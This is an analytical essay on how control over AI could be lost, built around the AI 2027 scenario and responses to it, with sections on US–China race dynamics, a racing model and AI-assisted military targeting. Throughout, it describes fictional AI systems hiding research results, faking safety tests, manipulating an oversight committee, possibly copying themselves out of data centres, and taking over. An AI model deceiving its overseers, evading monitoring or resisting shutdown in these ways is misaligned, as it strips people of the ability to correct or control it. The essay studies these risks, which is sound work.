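AI 2027 gives fairly clear answers to three of the four questions from the haulage example. The failure begins in OpenBrain's training of its models. Agent-5 gains coercive power in 2028, when commanders let it into the armed forces. The main pressure is fear of China, which Agent-5 later uses as an excuse to get itself deployed more widely.

The strict point of no return is harder to place, but it falls somewhere between December 2027 and late 2029, while the two countries are building their robot factories and automated armies. In December 2027, people could probably still switch Agent-5 off, and it moves cautiously because humans still have nuclear weapons and the advantage in physical strength. By late 2029, everyone knows that the machines would win a fight.

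The December date seems to be a judgement about whether people would shut the system down. From then on, the people who would have to give that order get much of their advice from the system itself. Similarly, a company's board can dismiss the chief executive at any meeting, but is unlikely to if the chief executive's office writes every report the board reads.

In AI 2027, people lose control first in a company and then in government offices, and the military buildup removes their means of regaining it. A ban on autonomous weapons in 2028 might still have helped a lot, even though it wouldn't have made any official suspicious of Agent-5, because people who had kept the physical ability to stop Agent-5 could have used it if they had discovered the deception a year later.

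The armed forces do appear earlier in the story. The Pentagon hires OpenBrain in late 2026 for cyber work, data analysis and research, and in August 2027 the White House asks the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese data centres. The extra autonomy Agent-5 receives in November covers defence research and cyberattacks on China. But as of August, nobody has connected the latest models to military command networks, and Agent-5 needs no weapons to win over the committee.

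Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, expects people to lose control slightly later, mostly in 2028. But in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, he agrees that "the game is basically over" once Agent-5 can influence the people meant to control it. He also expects Agent-4 to copy itself out of its data centres and prepare to retaliate if anyone shuts it down. Governments such as India's or Russia's might then shelter it in return for its help. In that version, trying to shut Agent-4 down could fail before anyone had built a robot army, so the strict point of no return would come before the military buildup. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider an escape possible but less likely, because people would eventually notice and Agent-4 has more to gain by keeping their trust.

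### Would the committee have stopped without China?

The October vote is good evidence for the usual reading of AI 2027 as a story about great-power rivalry. Those who want to keep using Agent-4 argue mainly that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would sacrifice America's lead. If two of the six members who voted to continue had changed sides, the committee would have voted 6–4 to slow down, and it's easy to imagine two doing so if DeepCent hadn't existed.

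American rivals wouldn't have put the same pressure on the committee. They are about six months behind, releasing models in July 2027 that are close to what OpenBrain had in January. The US government also has legal powers it could use to take over their data centres, as it does in the slowdown ending, but it has no such powers over a company in China.

The American vice president, JD Vance, has reasoned in a similar way. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* quotes an interview with Vance, who had read the scenario. When asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well.

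The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, evidently thinks that relations between the American and Chinese governments matter a great deal. Its later scenario, *AI 2040*, describes what the group thinks should happen. In that scenario, decisive action by the two governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Rivalry with China doesn't fully explain the committee's vote to continue in the race ending. In the slowdown ending, the committee faces the same Chinese company, the same two-month gap and the same evidence, and votes to slow down. Its members also stand to lose power if they slow the project. In November 2027, after the vote in the race ending, China is three months behind and offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees. Since China is now willing to pause,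 the Americans are continuing because they expect to win.

The race probably tipped the October vote, so it is a cause of the failure but not the point where the failure happens. This matters for the choice of treaty, because an agreement to slow AI development would have changed the committee's decision directly, while one limiting autonomous weapons would have left the committee with the same reasons to keep Agent-4 running.

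### What the slowdown ending changes

If the vote goes the other way, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, so they have to message each other in English. It brings in dozens of outside safety researchers, who question isolated copies about their earlier work. The copies can't coordinate their answers and contradict one another. Their lies reveal that Agent-4 has largely worked out how AI systems work internally and has been hiding the results so that it could use them to make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

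The company then builds Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it can't plot much without someone noticing. It speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. Researchers learn from its reasoning which training methods produce the intended goals, and they use those methods to train its successors.

Whether humans can read the models' reasoning is therefore one of the scenario's most important assumptions. In the race ending, OpenBrain has switched to models that reason in long strings of numbers, because these carry over a thousand times more information than words. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the story would be considerably more optimistic if the first AI systems to automate AI research still reasoned mostly in honest English. When they published the scenario, they knew of no leading company that had switched its best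 models to reasoning in numbers.

The military buildup continues despite the slowdown. OpenBrain loses its lead, so the government shuts down the AI projects of the company's five closest American rivals and sells OpenBrain most of their computing power. By February 2028 the president has chosen a strategy of defeating China. Both countries build robot armies and increasingly trust their AI systems.

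| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Vote in October 2027 | 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down |
| Who the leading American AI serves | Agent-4 | The Oversight Committee |
| A million robots a month | End of 2028 | Expected by mid-2028 |
| Treaty with China | 2029, secretly a bargain between misaligned AI systems | July 2028, with the White House fully informed |
| Outcome in 2030 | AI kills almost everyone | People govern, under American leadership |

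Automated armies appear in both endings of AI 2027, and slightly sooner in the one where Americans keep control. The endings differ in whether OpenBrain's AI is aligned by the time it gets weapons. This is the clearest evidence that the military buildup isn't where control is first lost.

China loses control in the slowdown ending. DeepCent suspects that its model has the same fault as Agent-4 but can't slow down without falling further behind, so the government settles for a quick fix that doesn't work. The next model, DeepCent-2, secretly offers to betray China in its negotiations with the American AI, and around 2030 it helps overthrow the government. Rivalry leads fairly directly to loss of control here, though again through a decision about which model to trust.

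Americans keep control only in the narrow sense that it rests with a committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. Once the robot army is stronger than the human one, whoever commands the AI commands the country's armed force. Kokotajlo and colleagues leave open whether the committee gives up this power or keeps it permanently.

AI 2027 doesn't recommend either ending as a plan, and it calls the slowdown's technical assumptions optimistic. Harms thinks the slowdown relies on "wildly optimistic miracles". He expects that a country that stopped alone would lose its lead, and that if both countries stopped, some developers would take their models elsewhere. Comparing the endings therefore shows what the authors think the outcome depends on, but it isn't evidence that a real committee could recover so well.

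### How fast could AI take over AI research?

The plot of AI 2027 depends on AI doing AI research. AI matches the best human coders in March 2027 and far surpasses people at every mental task by December. To date each step, Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated how long human researchers would need, then shortened that time to account for AI's help, while allowing for bottlenecks. In March, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast, partly because experiments need scarce computing power.

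Most of the published criticism concerns how soon this process starts. The forecast extends a trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. That length has doubled at fairly regular intervals, but much of the forecast assumes "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling took six months and each later one took 10% less time than the last, all the doublings together would take 60 months (6 ÷ 0.1). AI could then handle tasks of any length within five years, however short its tasks were at the start.

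In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal (2025) found many problems with the forecasting model. *The practical value of flawed models* calls the shape of the model's curve unjustified, and its author had set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero when experimenting with the code. The forecasters corrected some mistakes but still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility.

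In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their most likely year, while their median estimates were somewhat later. Kokotajlo later moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software staff, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

A slower pace of AI progress could change the order of events in the scenario, while a later start would only postpone them. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the progress they fit into 2027 could plausibly take up to five times as long. Over five years, armed forces might give weapons to earlier, weaker AI systems before any company built something like Agent-5, and control might then be lost first in the military. Harms expects a slightly slower pace than the scenario's, partly because coordinating so many AI workers would take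 more and more computing power, but he doesn't expect a long delay.

### Does the plot need superhuman persuasion?

Agent-5 is far better at politics than any human, but Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that the plot would work even if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. The committee has already decided that the AI is probably safe, so Agent-5 only has to keep the members from changing their minds. Its faked test results seem more important than its persuasiveness, because even a sceptical official would have trouble arguing against an AI that had passed every check.

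In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests giving people AI advisers that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. He thinks it might be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions. An adviser could help even if it were somewhat weaker than an AI trying to persuade its user.

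This would be a real obstacle for Agent-5 if someone other than OpenBrain supplied the advisers. But OpenBrain's American rivals are months behind, and in the last months of 2027 OpenBrain makes a year's worth of normal progress every week. An adviser from another company might then be too weak to spot the fake tool. It would have a better chance in October, when the committee is still weighing evidence that human researchers can follow.

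### Could China be two months behind?

DeepCent trails OpenBrain by about six months in mid-2026. The gap shrinks to two months by August 2027, after Chinese spies steal an earlier model, Agent-2, and OpenBrain's research secrets. Much of the pressure on the committee therefore comes from OpenBrain's poor security. With a six-month lead, OpenBrain could have spent October and November investigating Agent-4 and still been ahead in late December.

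Harms doubts that China would use so many of its spying opportunities to steal a model, since it seems content to follow closely and copy ideas. Yet he thinks China could be level with the United States by August 2027, or even ahead, if it merged its AI projects and the United States didn't merge its own. Harms and *AI 2027 Response* both object to giving OpenBrain such a clear lead over other American companies. By contrast, Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures Blogging and AMA* points to the team's case for expecting the United States to stay ahead in the near future.

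These objections would affect the vote differently. If the gap were smaller, a pause would look even riskier to the committee. If it were much larger, the argument about losing to China would be weak, and the committee would have to use the evidence about Agent-4 to defend its decision.

*AI 2027 Response* also questions two steps that involve only AI systems. Agent-4 might hold back its work rather than build a more powerful successor that it couldn't be sure of controlling, and Agent-5 might have little reason to bargain with a much weaker Chinese system. If Agent-4 stalled, people would have more time before officials came to rely on Agent-5. A failed bargain would come too late to provide that time, though it might leave the two AI systems as rivals.

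### Could robots and weapons arrive so quickly?

Kokotajlo and colleagues model the conversion of factories to robot production on the Second World War, when car plants switched to making tanks and aircraft. They assume AI managers could make a similar change about five times as fast. The United States builds about a million cars a month, so they estimate that converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. The robot economy could then double in about a year, compared with roughly 20 years for today's economy.

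Harms thinks the scenario has too many human-shaped robots, because billions of people can already follow instructions and other machines would suit most jobs better. If so, a takeover would be easier, since it would need less new hardware. Steckler's point that military procurement is slow is a bigger problem for the plot. If the robots took ten years to arrive instead of one, people would keep the physical means to stop Agent-5 for most of that time, even if their leaders still trusted it.

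Buterin's main objection is that AI 2027 gives the leading AI enormous powers but leaves everyone else's defences unchanged. Medicine in the scenario has cured most diseases by 2029, so people should also have much better protection against biological weapons. He estimates that better air filtering could cut the spread of airborne diseases fourfold, fast warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures could cut it by a factor of 18, enough to stop even measles from spreading. Sensors that detect unknown viruses could also raise the alarm before the AI activates them with a chemical spray. Even a fair chance that the attack would partly fail might deter an AI that was already in a powerful position.

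These defences work only if someone other than Consensus-1 runs them. Buterin states this condition, but in the race ending the AI has captured governments and media by 2030, and the treaty has removed its only serious rival. His argument supports keeping several independent AI systems and local defences more than it supports expecting people to survive this ending. If the defences did deter an attack, people would be alive but still not in control. Harms doesn't expect Consensus-1 to need a biological weapon, and thinks it might keep people in something like domestication.

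Buterin also sees a larger role for the armed forces than the scenario's dates suggest. He would slow dangerous AI with a treaty on the most advanced computing hardware. But he considers military-adjacent actors the main source of risk and expects them to push for exemptions. If they succeeded, the most dangerous development might continue only in military projects.

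## Do the military-centred scenarios depend on a race between great powers?

Fear of China probably decides the committee's vote in AI 2027. In the slower accounts, fear of a rival is one reason armies give machines control of weapons. These scenarios depend on leaders believing they are in a race, whether or not they are, because leaders who were mistaken could make the same decisions.

### Declaring an emergency

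Securitization is the political act of presenting an issue as an existential threat that justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in a 1998 book. A person or body with authority tells an audience that something the audience values won't survive without urgent action. If the audience agrees, the speaker can set aside the usual rules, for instance by acting in secret. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* explains that the three scholars compared this to making a promise or naming a ship, because saying the words changes the situation.

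Suppose a defence minister tells parliament that an enemy could use foreign-made cranes to shut the country's ports. If parliament is convinced, the minister can replace the cranes without inviting bids, whether or not anyone could really have hijacked them. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) point out in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that successful securitization shows only that the speaker was persuasive.

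Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" fits the pattern closely. He warned American readers that the free world's survival was at stake if China took the lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most mental work as well as people. The essay's measures, as listed in Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, include giving AI labs the level of security that protects a B-21 bomber and using nuclear deterrence to protect American data centres. Aschenbrenner expected the government to absorb the leading labs into a national project by 2027 or 2028. He wrote that he would almost never support heavy government involvement in industry, so these measures were exceptional by his own standards.

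*Against Aschenbrenner* objects that Aschenbrenner's essay helps create the dangerous world it claims to describe. It draws on work by Nathan Sears, who argued that twentieth-century governments failed to eliminate existential threats because they put the nation's security ahead of humanity's.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed 25 American texts and statements about AI from government, technical organisations and the press. The technical organisations mostly described a danger to all of humanity that called for a global response. Some government texts named an adversary and demanded urgent action, while others, such as President Biden's 2023 order on AI, mainly described risks to manage with precautions and rules. Treating AI as a security issue therefore doesn't have to start a race, and whether it does depends largely on whom the speaker wants to protect and from what.

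Aschenbrenner also thought that racing would make AI safer, because a country with a comfortable lead could spend part of it on alignment. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that this assumes China would let the United States build superintelligence first without going to war. It also assumes that the American government would use its lead for safety, although the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would be aligned. A monopoly on such AI could also help a dictator at home.

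### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also treat AI as a matter of national security, but they expect rivals to stop anyone who gets close to winning the race. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then led the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state that built a superintelligent system could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system, and that everyone might die if it lost control. Its rivals would therefore try to disable the project before the system was built.

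*Superintelligence Strategy* calls this deterrent Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would first spy on a rival's AI project. It might then bribe or blackmail insiders to tamper with the training data, or have hackers quietly degrade the training. If that failed, it could openly attack the cooling systems or nearby power plants, and as a last resort it could bomb the data centres or threaten other targets. No state would try for an AI monopoly, because it would expect its rivals to respond this way.

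Hendrycks and colleagues think that this standoff already exists, because a giant data centre is much easier to sabotage than to protect. They therefore oppose an American "Manhattan Project" for AGI, which a congressional commission recommended in 2024. They argue that China could see the site by satellite and wouldn't wait for the project to succeed. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them.

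They also worry that rivalry makes leaders accept too much risk. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Officials who feared defeat might accept a 10% chance of losing control of AI, which is more than 30,000 times higher.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would carry out such attacks. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not be enough, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres would be a drastic response to work that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a state might do so again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of the same authors, expects sabotage to slow AI progress rather than stop it permanently. It also warns that if AI projects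 became very hard to hack, states could threaten them only with missiles, and deterrence might then cause the war it was meant to prevent.

### How a race makes teams less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how a race affects safety. Several teams (*n*) compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has an ability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losing teams took.

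Each team's payoff depends on the outcome:

- 1 if its own AI works
- 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works
- 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it

The letter *e* stands for enmity. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1.5, and neither knows anyone's ability, including its own. Both start at a safety level of 0.9. If one team lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.0067. Winning is worth 0.9 to it on average and losing is worth nothing, so it gains about 0.006. It also loses 0.005, because the chance of disaster rises by 0.01 in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team benefits from cutting safety, and the other team has the same incentive.

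They stop at 0.75, where the gain and the loss are equal. The risk of disaster is then 25%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.375. Each could expect 0.5 if both stayed fully safe, but neither can rely on the other to do so. In general, teams without information choose *s* = *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*), or full safety if that comes to more than 1.

With *µ* still at 1.5, the model's formulas give these risks of disaster:

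| | Teams know nobody's ability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Less enmity always reduces the risk. Adding teams usually increases it, except when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many rivals.

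More surprisingly, knowing about the teams' abilities makes things worse. A team that knows it is weak compensates by taking risks. When everyone's ability is public, the leader cuts safety just enough that catching up isn't worth the risk for the second team. The leader's safety level is its lead in ability divided by *e*. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.2 leaves an 80% risk of disaster, while a lead of 1 or more lets the leader be completely safe.

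This partly supports Aschenbrenner, because a big enough lead makes the winner careful. But teams in the model get their ability by luck, so it leaves out any risks a country takes to build its lead. The result about knowledge is a problem for Hendrycks and colleagues, who want rivals to see into each other's data centres. However, the model's teams can't threaten sabotage or sign a treaty, and states would need information about each other to do either. Openness might therefore be dangerous by itself but useful as part of an agreement.

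The model also shows why a false belief in a race would matter. In the first example, a team that wrongly believed it had an equal rival would still choose a safety level of 0.75. With nobody else competing, it would be certain to win, but there would be a 25% chance of disaster.

### Who says there is a race?

The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the United States may be making this mistake. In his chapter "The most dangerous fiction", which Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* similarly says that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

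Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, describes how companies have used the story of a race with China. In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an AGI "Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. OpenAI's proposals for Trump's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, in part to argue for relaxing copyright rules.

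Wang's company won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America had to win "the AI War". But less than two months later, he, Hendrycks and Schmidt published their warning against trying to win a monopoly on superintelligence.

People who profit from a claim may still be right, so Chinese policy is better evidence than their motives. According to Transformer, China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on getting industries to use AI, partly to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. China's main planning agency compares AI to steam engines and electricity rather than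 to a decisive weapon. The government also hasn't pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would probably require.

Some evidence points towards a race. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, though they spend far less than American companies. Public documents may also leave out what officials plan in private. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that Beijing's internal deliberations are opaque, so researchers must infer its intentions from public statements and rule changes.

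Overall, the evidence suggests that China wants to be strong in AI but isn't making an all-out attempt to reach superintelligence first. Its emphasis on practical uses suits a country with fewer advanced chips and less money to spend on them, so its priorities could change if it had more of both. American talk of a race could also help to start one. Transformer reports that a participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained that the new American AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made it harder for people in China to argue for safety rules.

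### What the two governments have done

American export controls have been inconsistent. The Biden administration broadly restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, partly because some officials believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance. The Trump administration loosened the controls, notably by allowing Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under conditions. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, preferred that Chinese AI run on American chips. Yet Modern Diplomacy's *The Power of the AI Chip* (2026) reports that the United States restricted shipments of chipmaking machinery to factories in China.

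In November 2026, the administration tightened the rules again. Until then, Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could rent time on them in other countries, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* explains. The new rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that it took effect on 19 November.

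The government announced the rule the same week as Trump's planned visit to China, while officials disagreed about how to regulate chip sales, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). The announcement also came amid a scandal over alleged Chinese spying involving Nvidia. The rule is therefore evidence of rivalry, but not necessarily of a plan to reach superintelligence first.

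China has tried to depend less on American technology. In 2025, its government summoned Nvidia over suspected security flaws in the company's chips, which Nvidia denied. UTS (2025), a university in Sydney, expected Beijing to push harder for a complete set of Chinese chips and software. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travel to the United States for security reasons.

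Neither government has openly taken over its leading AI companies to build superintelligence. The 2025 American plan removes regulations and speeds up government purchases of AI, especially by the Defense Department, but leaves development to private firms. China's government tightly controls how AI is used in areas such as finance and public services. Rendall and colleagues don't yet see secrecy and technology controls like those of the nuclear arms race. Aschenbrenner's deadline for a national project hasn't passed, but Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 was a move away from one.

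The two governments also started to talk about AI risks. In September 2026, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he was open to discussing shared risks with China (Curi and Caputo, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, 2026). Officials from both countries then discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI (eNCA, *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China*, 2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at the White House to set up a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

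In a speech in November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. An alert might help after an accident, but it wouldn't have given the committee in AI 2027 a reason to stop using Agent-4.

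The American government therefore talks as if it were in a race but doesn't consistently act that way, since a country determined to reach superintelligence first would be unlikely to sell powerful chips to its rival. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) distinguishes seeking a general technological advantage from racing to superintelligence, and the record so far fits the first better. That is only moderately reassuring, because leaders who already talk about winning could quickly start racing if they thought the other side was about to succeed.

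### The military pathway without a race

Much of the plot of the fast military scenarios depends on the two countries racing to superintelligence. Without that race, leaders would have less reason to keep using an AI they distrusted, build robot armies within a year, or sabotage each other's data centres. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would also be less likely to turn into a war over AI.

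Ordinary military rivalry would remain even without a race between great powers. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a gradual version in which armies adopt AI through many small, sensible decisions that each save time or money. Eventually, removing it would leave a country defenceless against a better-equipped enemy. That enemy doesn't have to be a great power or be developing superintelligence. A small country might let AI software bought abroad run its air defences because a neighbour's missiles could arrive in four minutes.

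Nuclear launch decisions could also be automated without a race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and that the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. A state could be losing ground because its economy is shrinking or its submarines are getting old. Critch's flash wars don't need such a race either.

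Even a country without foreign enemies might automate its forces if its ruler feared a popular uprising and worried that human soldiers would refuse orders.

All of these routes are slower, so armies would have more time to test what they buy. But peace between the United States and China wouldn't necessarily make the AI itself safer. The teams in the racing model don't have to be countries, and American companies would still be competing with one another. An army in no hurry could still buy a system that a company had rushed to finish.

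## How much have armed forces delegated to AI so far?

Armies already use AI in combat, mostly to find targets and plan attacks. How much authority this gives the machines depends on which of four jobs they do:

- **Analysis:** AI sorts information, for instance by marking the trucks in drone footage.
- **Nomination:** AI proposes which trucks to attack, and in what order.
- **Authority to fire:** AI releases a weapon without a person approving that particular attack.
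- **Command:** AI decides what the force does next, such as which units attack and where.

Formally, armed forces delegate to AI only when they give it authority to fire or to command. But when AI nominates targets and the people who approve them have no time to judge them, the decision can pass to the AI without any change in the rules. Some disasters involving AI have a simpler cause than delegation, since armies also hit the wrong buildings before they had AI.

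### Maven in the war on Iran

The best-documented system is the US military's Project Maven. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to search drone footage for militant hideouts, according to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven only analyzed the footage, but its analysis could lead to deaths. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, writes that the attack killed two farm workers on their way home from an olive press and that a third man lost his arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim.

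By 2026, Maven did much more. The current version, built by the software company Palantir, combines radar signals, satellite images and intercepted communications into one picture. It ranks targets by importance, finds the unit best placed to strike each one and suggests which weapons to use. After an attack, it can use the damage reports to produce a new target list within minutes. It also drafts some of the plans that commanders used to get from their staff. Anthropic's Claude has been part of the system since late 2024.

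The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. The White House counted over 13,000 targets struck by American forces in the first 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when.

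The two countries had spent "thousands of hours" preparing their target lists before the war, according to a Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). The rate of a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, therefore doesn't show how long officers had to review each one.

Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) gives a better reason to worry. It reports that the head of the agency that ran Maven said Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, and that a 20-person team using it had outperformed the 2,000-strong targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people tried to check 1,000 decisions an hour, with one person checking each decision, they would have 72 seconds for each.

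Israel's use of an AI system called Lavender in Gaza is the clearest known case of people approving a system's recommendations too quickly to judge them. Lavender at one stage listed 37,000 people as potential targets because of apparent links to Hamas. An Israeli intelligence source described spending 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". A person formally made each decision, but in practice the software's output mostly determined it.

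The speed of the strikes didn't win the war on Iran. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, and in late November Iran was still attacking American forces. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. This resembles Christiano's 2019 warning about goals that are easy to measure, except that here people chose the measure.

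### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported that the strike killed 157 people, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that it was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

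The building had once been part of a naval base. Walls had separated it from the base since 2015, and satellite images showed a play area by 2017. But American records still listed it as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Some intelligence analysts had noticed the changes, but the main targeting database didn't include them, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), a summary of Bloomberg's investigation.

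Bloomberg's sources said that Maven then recommended the site for attack, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes. No specialist in civilian harm assessed the site. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had ended the Pentagon's main programme for reducing such harm in 2025 and had lowered the level of approval needed for lethal force.

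Other officials blamed people. Some told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who pointed to out-of-date information. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site hadn't already been on a target list.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played, but he thought the strike had respected the company's principle that "a human makes the final decision". The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) pointed out that Amodei's two statements are hard to reconcile, because a company that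 doesn't know how the military used its model can't know whether officers followed the principle.

The Minab strike seems to have started as an ordinary error. The United States made a similar one without AI in 1999, when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence officers got another target's location wrong and their databases failed to show that the embassy had moved. In Minab, hasty approval probably made the error harder to catch. Comparing new satellite photos with old ones would have revealed the walls, but someone had to ask for the comparison and have time to look at it. There is no sign that Maven had authority to order the strike or pursued an aim of its own.

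Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The software company in the code review study similarly let AI do more of the checking when people couldn't keep up. AI might well notice a playground that a tired analyst misses. But if officers come to trust the AI's checks as much as some of them trusted the recommendations, they will have even less reason to check the intelligence themselves.

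### Who can fire?

For decades, armed forces have given machines limited authority to fire. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect and shoot at incoming missiles by itself because a crew would be too slow. People decide when to switch it on, and it defends only the area around the ship.

In Ukraine, radio jamming has led both sides to give attack drones more independence. Typically, an operator picks a target and the drone steers itself for the last stretch, even if it loses its signal. Kateryna Bondar estimated in a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used small swarms more than 100 times. People chose the area and approved the strike, but the drones' software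 coordinated which would attack and when.

Armed forces have given machines more authority, but in small steps. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Military Times that he has repeatedly had to decide how much AI to put in his weapons. He faces this choice because a drone that needs a radio link is useless when the enemy jams the link.

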